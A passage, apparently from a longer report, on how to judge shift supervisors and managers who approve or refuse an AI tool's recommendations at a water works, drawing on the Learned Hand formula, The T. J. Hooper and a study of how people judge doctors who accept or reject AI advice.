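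The same question arises for a shift supervisor, and the answer depends on how much time and information the job allowed. A supervisor with 40 seconds for a request cannot fairly be held responsible for skipping a four-minute check, nor can one who saw only the AI's conclusion be held responsible for missing contrary readings that the screen left out. But a supervisor who had ten minutes and a hand test that contradicted the AI, and who approved the step without reading the test result, should answer for that.

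The power to refuse is the hardest of these conditions to verify. A supervisor may have a "refuse" button and still feel unable to use it, for instance if refusing requires a written report and approving takes only a click. The supervisor also needs a workable alternative after refusing, such as dosing by hand or closing remote access. The works can count how many refusals managers overruled and ask what happened to the people who refused. A year without refusals may mean that the tool is excellent, or that people avoid refusing because of the extra work or the consequences.

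Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person with the same information and time would probably have done the same. The exercises with inserted errors can help answer that question. If six out of ten approvers in them accept a particular kind of false all-clear, disciplining the one who accepted it during a real incident will not fix the cause.

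Naming an approver is still useful, because without a name each person in the room may wait for someone else to decide. Before the tool goes into use, a senior manager should also sign a statement of its measured error rate, the staffing on each shift and the time allowed for each request. An investigator can then ask the supervisor about the decision and the manager about the conditions in which it was made. The SC Media UK headline *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* indicates that British lawmakers have considered how far such accountability should go.

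### Refusing advice that turns out to be right

An approver can also face blame for refusing a sound recommendation. None of the rules above requires anyone to follow advice simply because an AI gave it. In a negligence claim, a court would usually ask whether the refusal was reasonable given what the approver knew or should have known.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed this question as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The earlier break-even calculation, which makes much the same comparison, favoured stopping the dosing PLC for an alarm with a 50% chance of being real when the tank was full, but not when it was nearly empty. Refusing to stop would therefore be hard to defend with a full tank but reasonable with a nearly empty one, even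 if the attack later proved real. Courts seldom have figures this neat and use the formula mainly as a way of thinking, but it shows why the record should include the tank level.

An older American case suggests that a company could also be at fault for having no warning system. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm, and the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the weather forecasts. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time, but the court rejected common practice as a defence and held the tugs' owner liable. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to AI-produced threat intelligence, and the argument would be weak while tools remain as error-prone as those in the published tests.

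A medical study offers some evidence of how jurors might see a refusal to follow AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not bring similar leniency. Participants judged short stories rather than trials, and stopping a pump differs from choosing a drug dose, but the result suggests that following an AI's advice may sometimes feel legally safer.

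That pressure adds to automation bias, and a plant can make it worse by disciplining people only for refusals that turn out badly. The works' management could promise in writing to judge each decision on what the approver knew at the time, and confirm that the company's insurance covers its approvers. In return, approvers should give a reason for each refusal and set a time to review it. The supervisor who refused to stop the pump at 22:35 had another hand test done at 23:00, which would have exposed a slower overdose before much of it reached the town.
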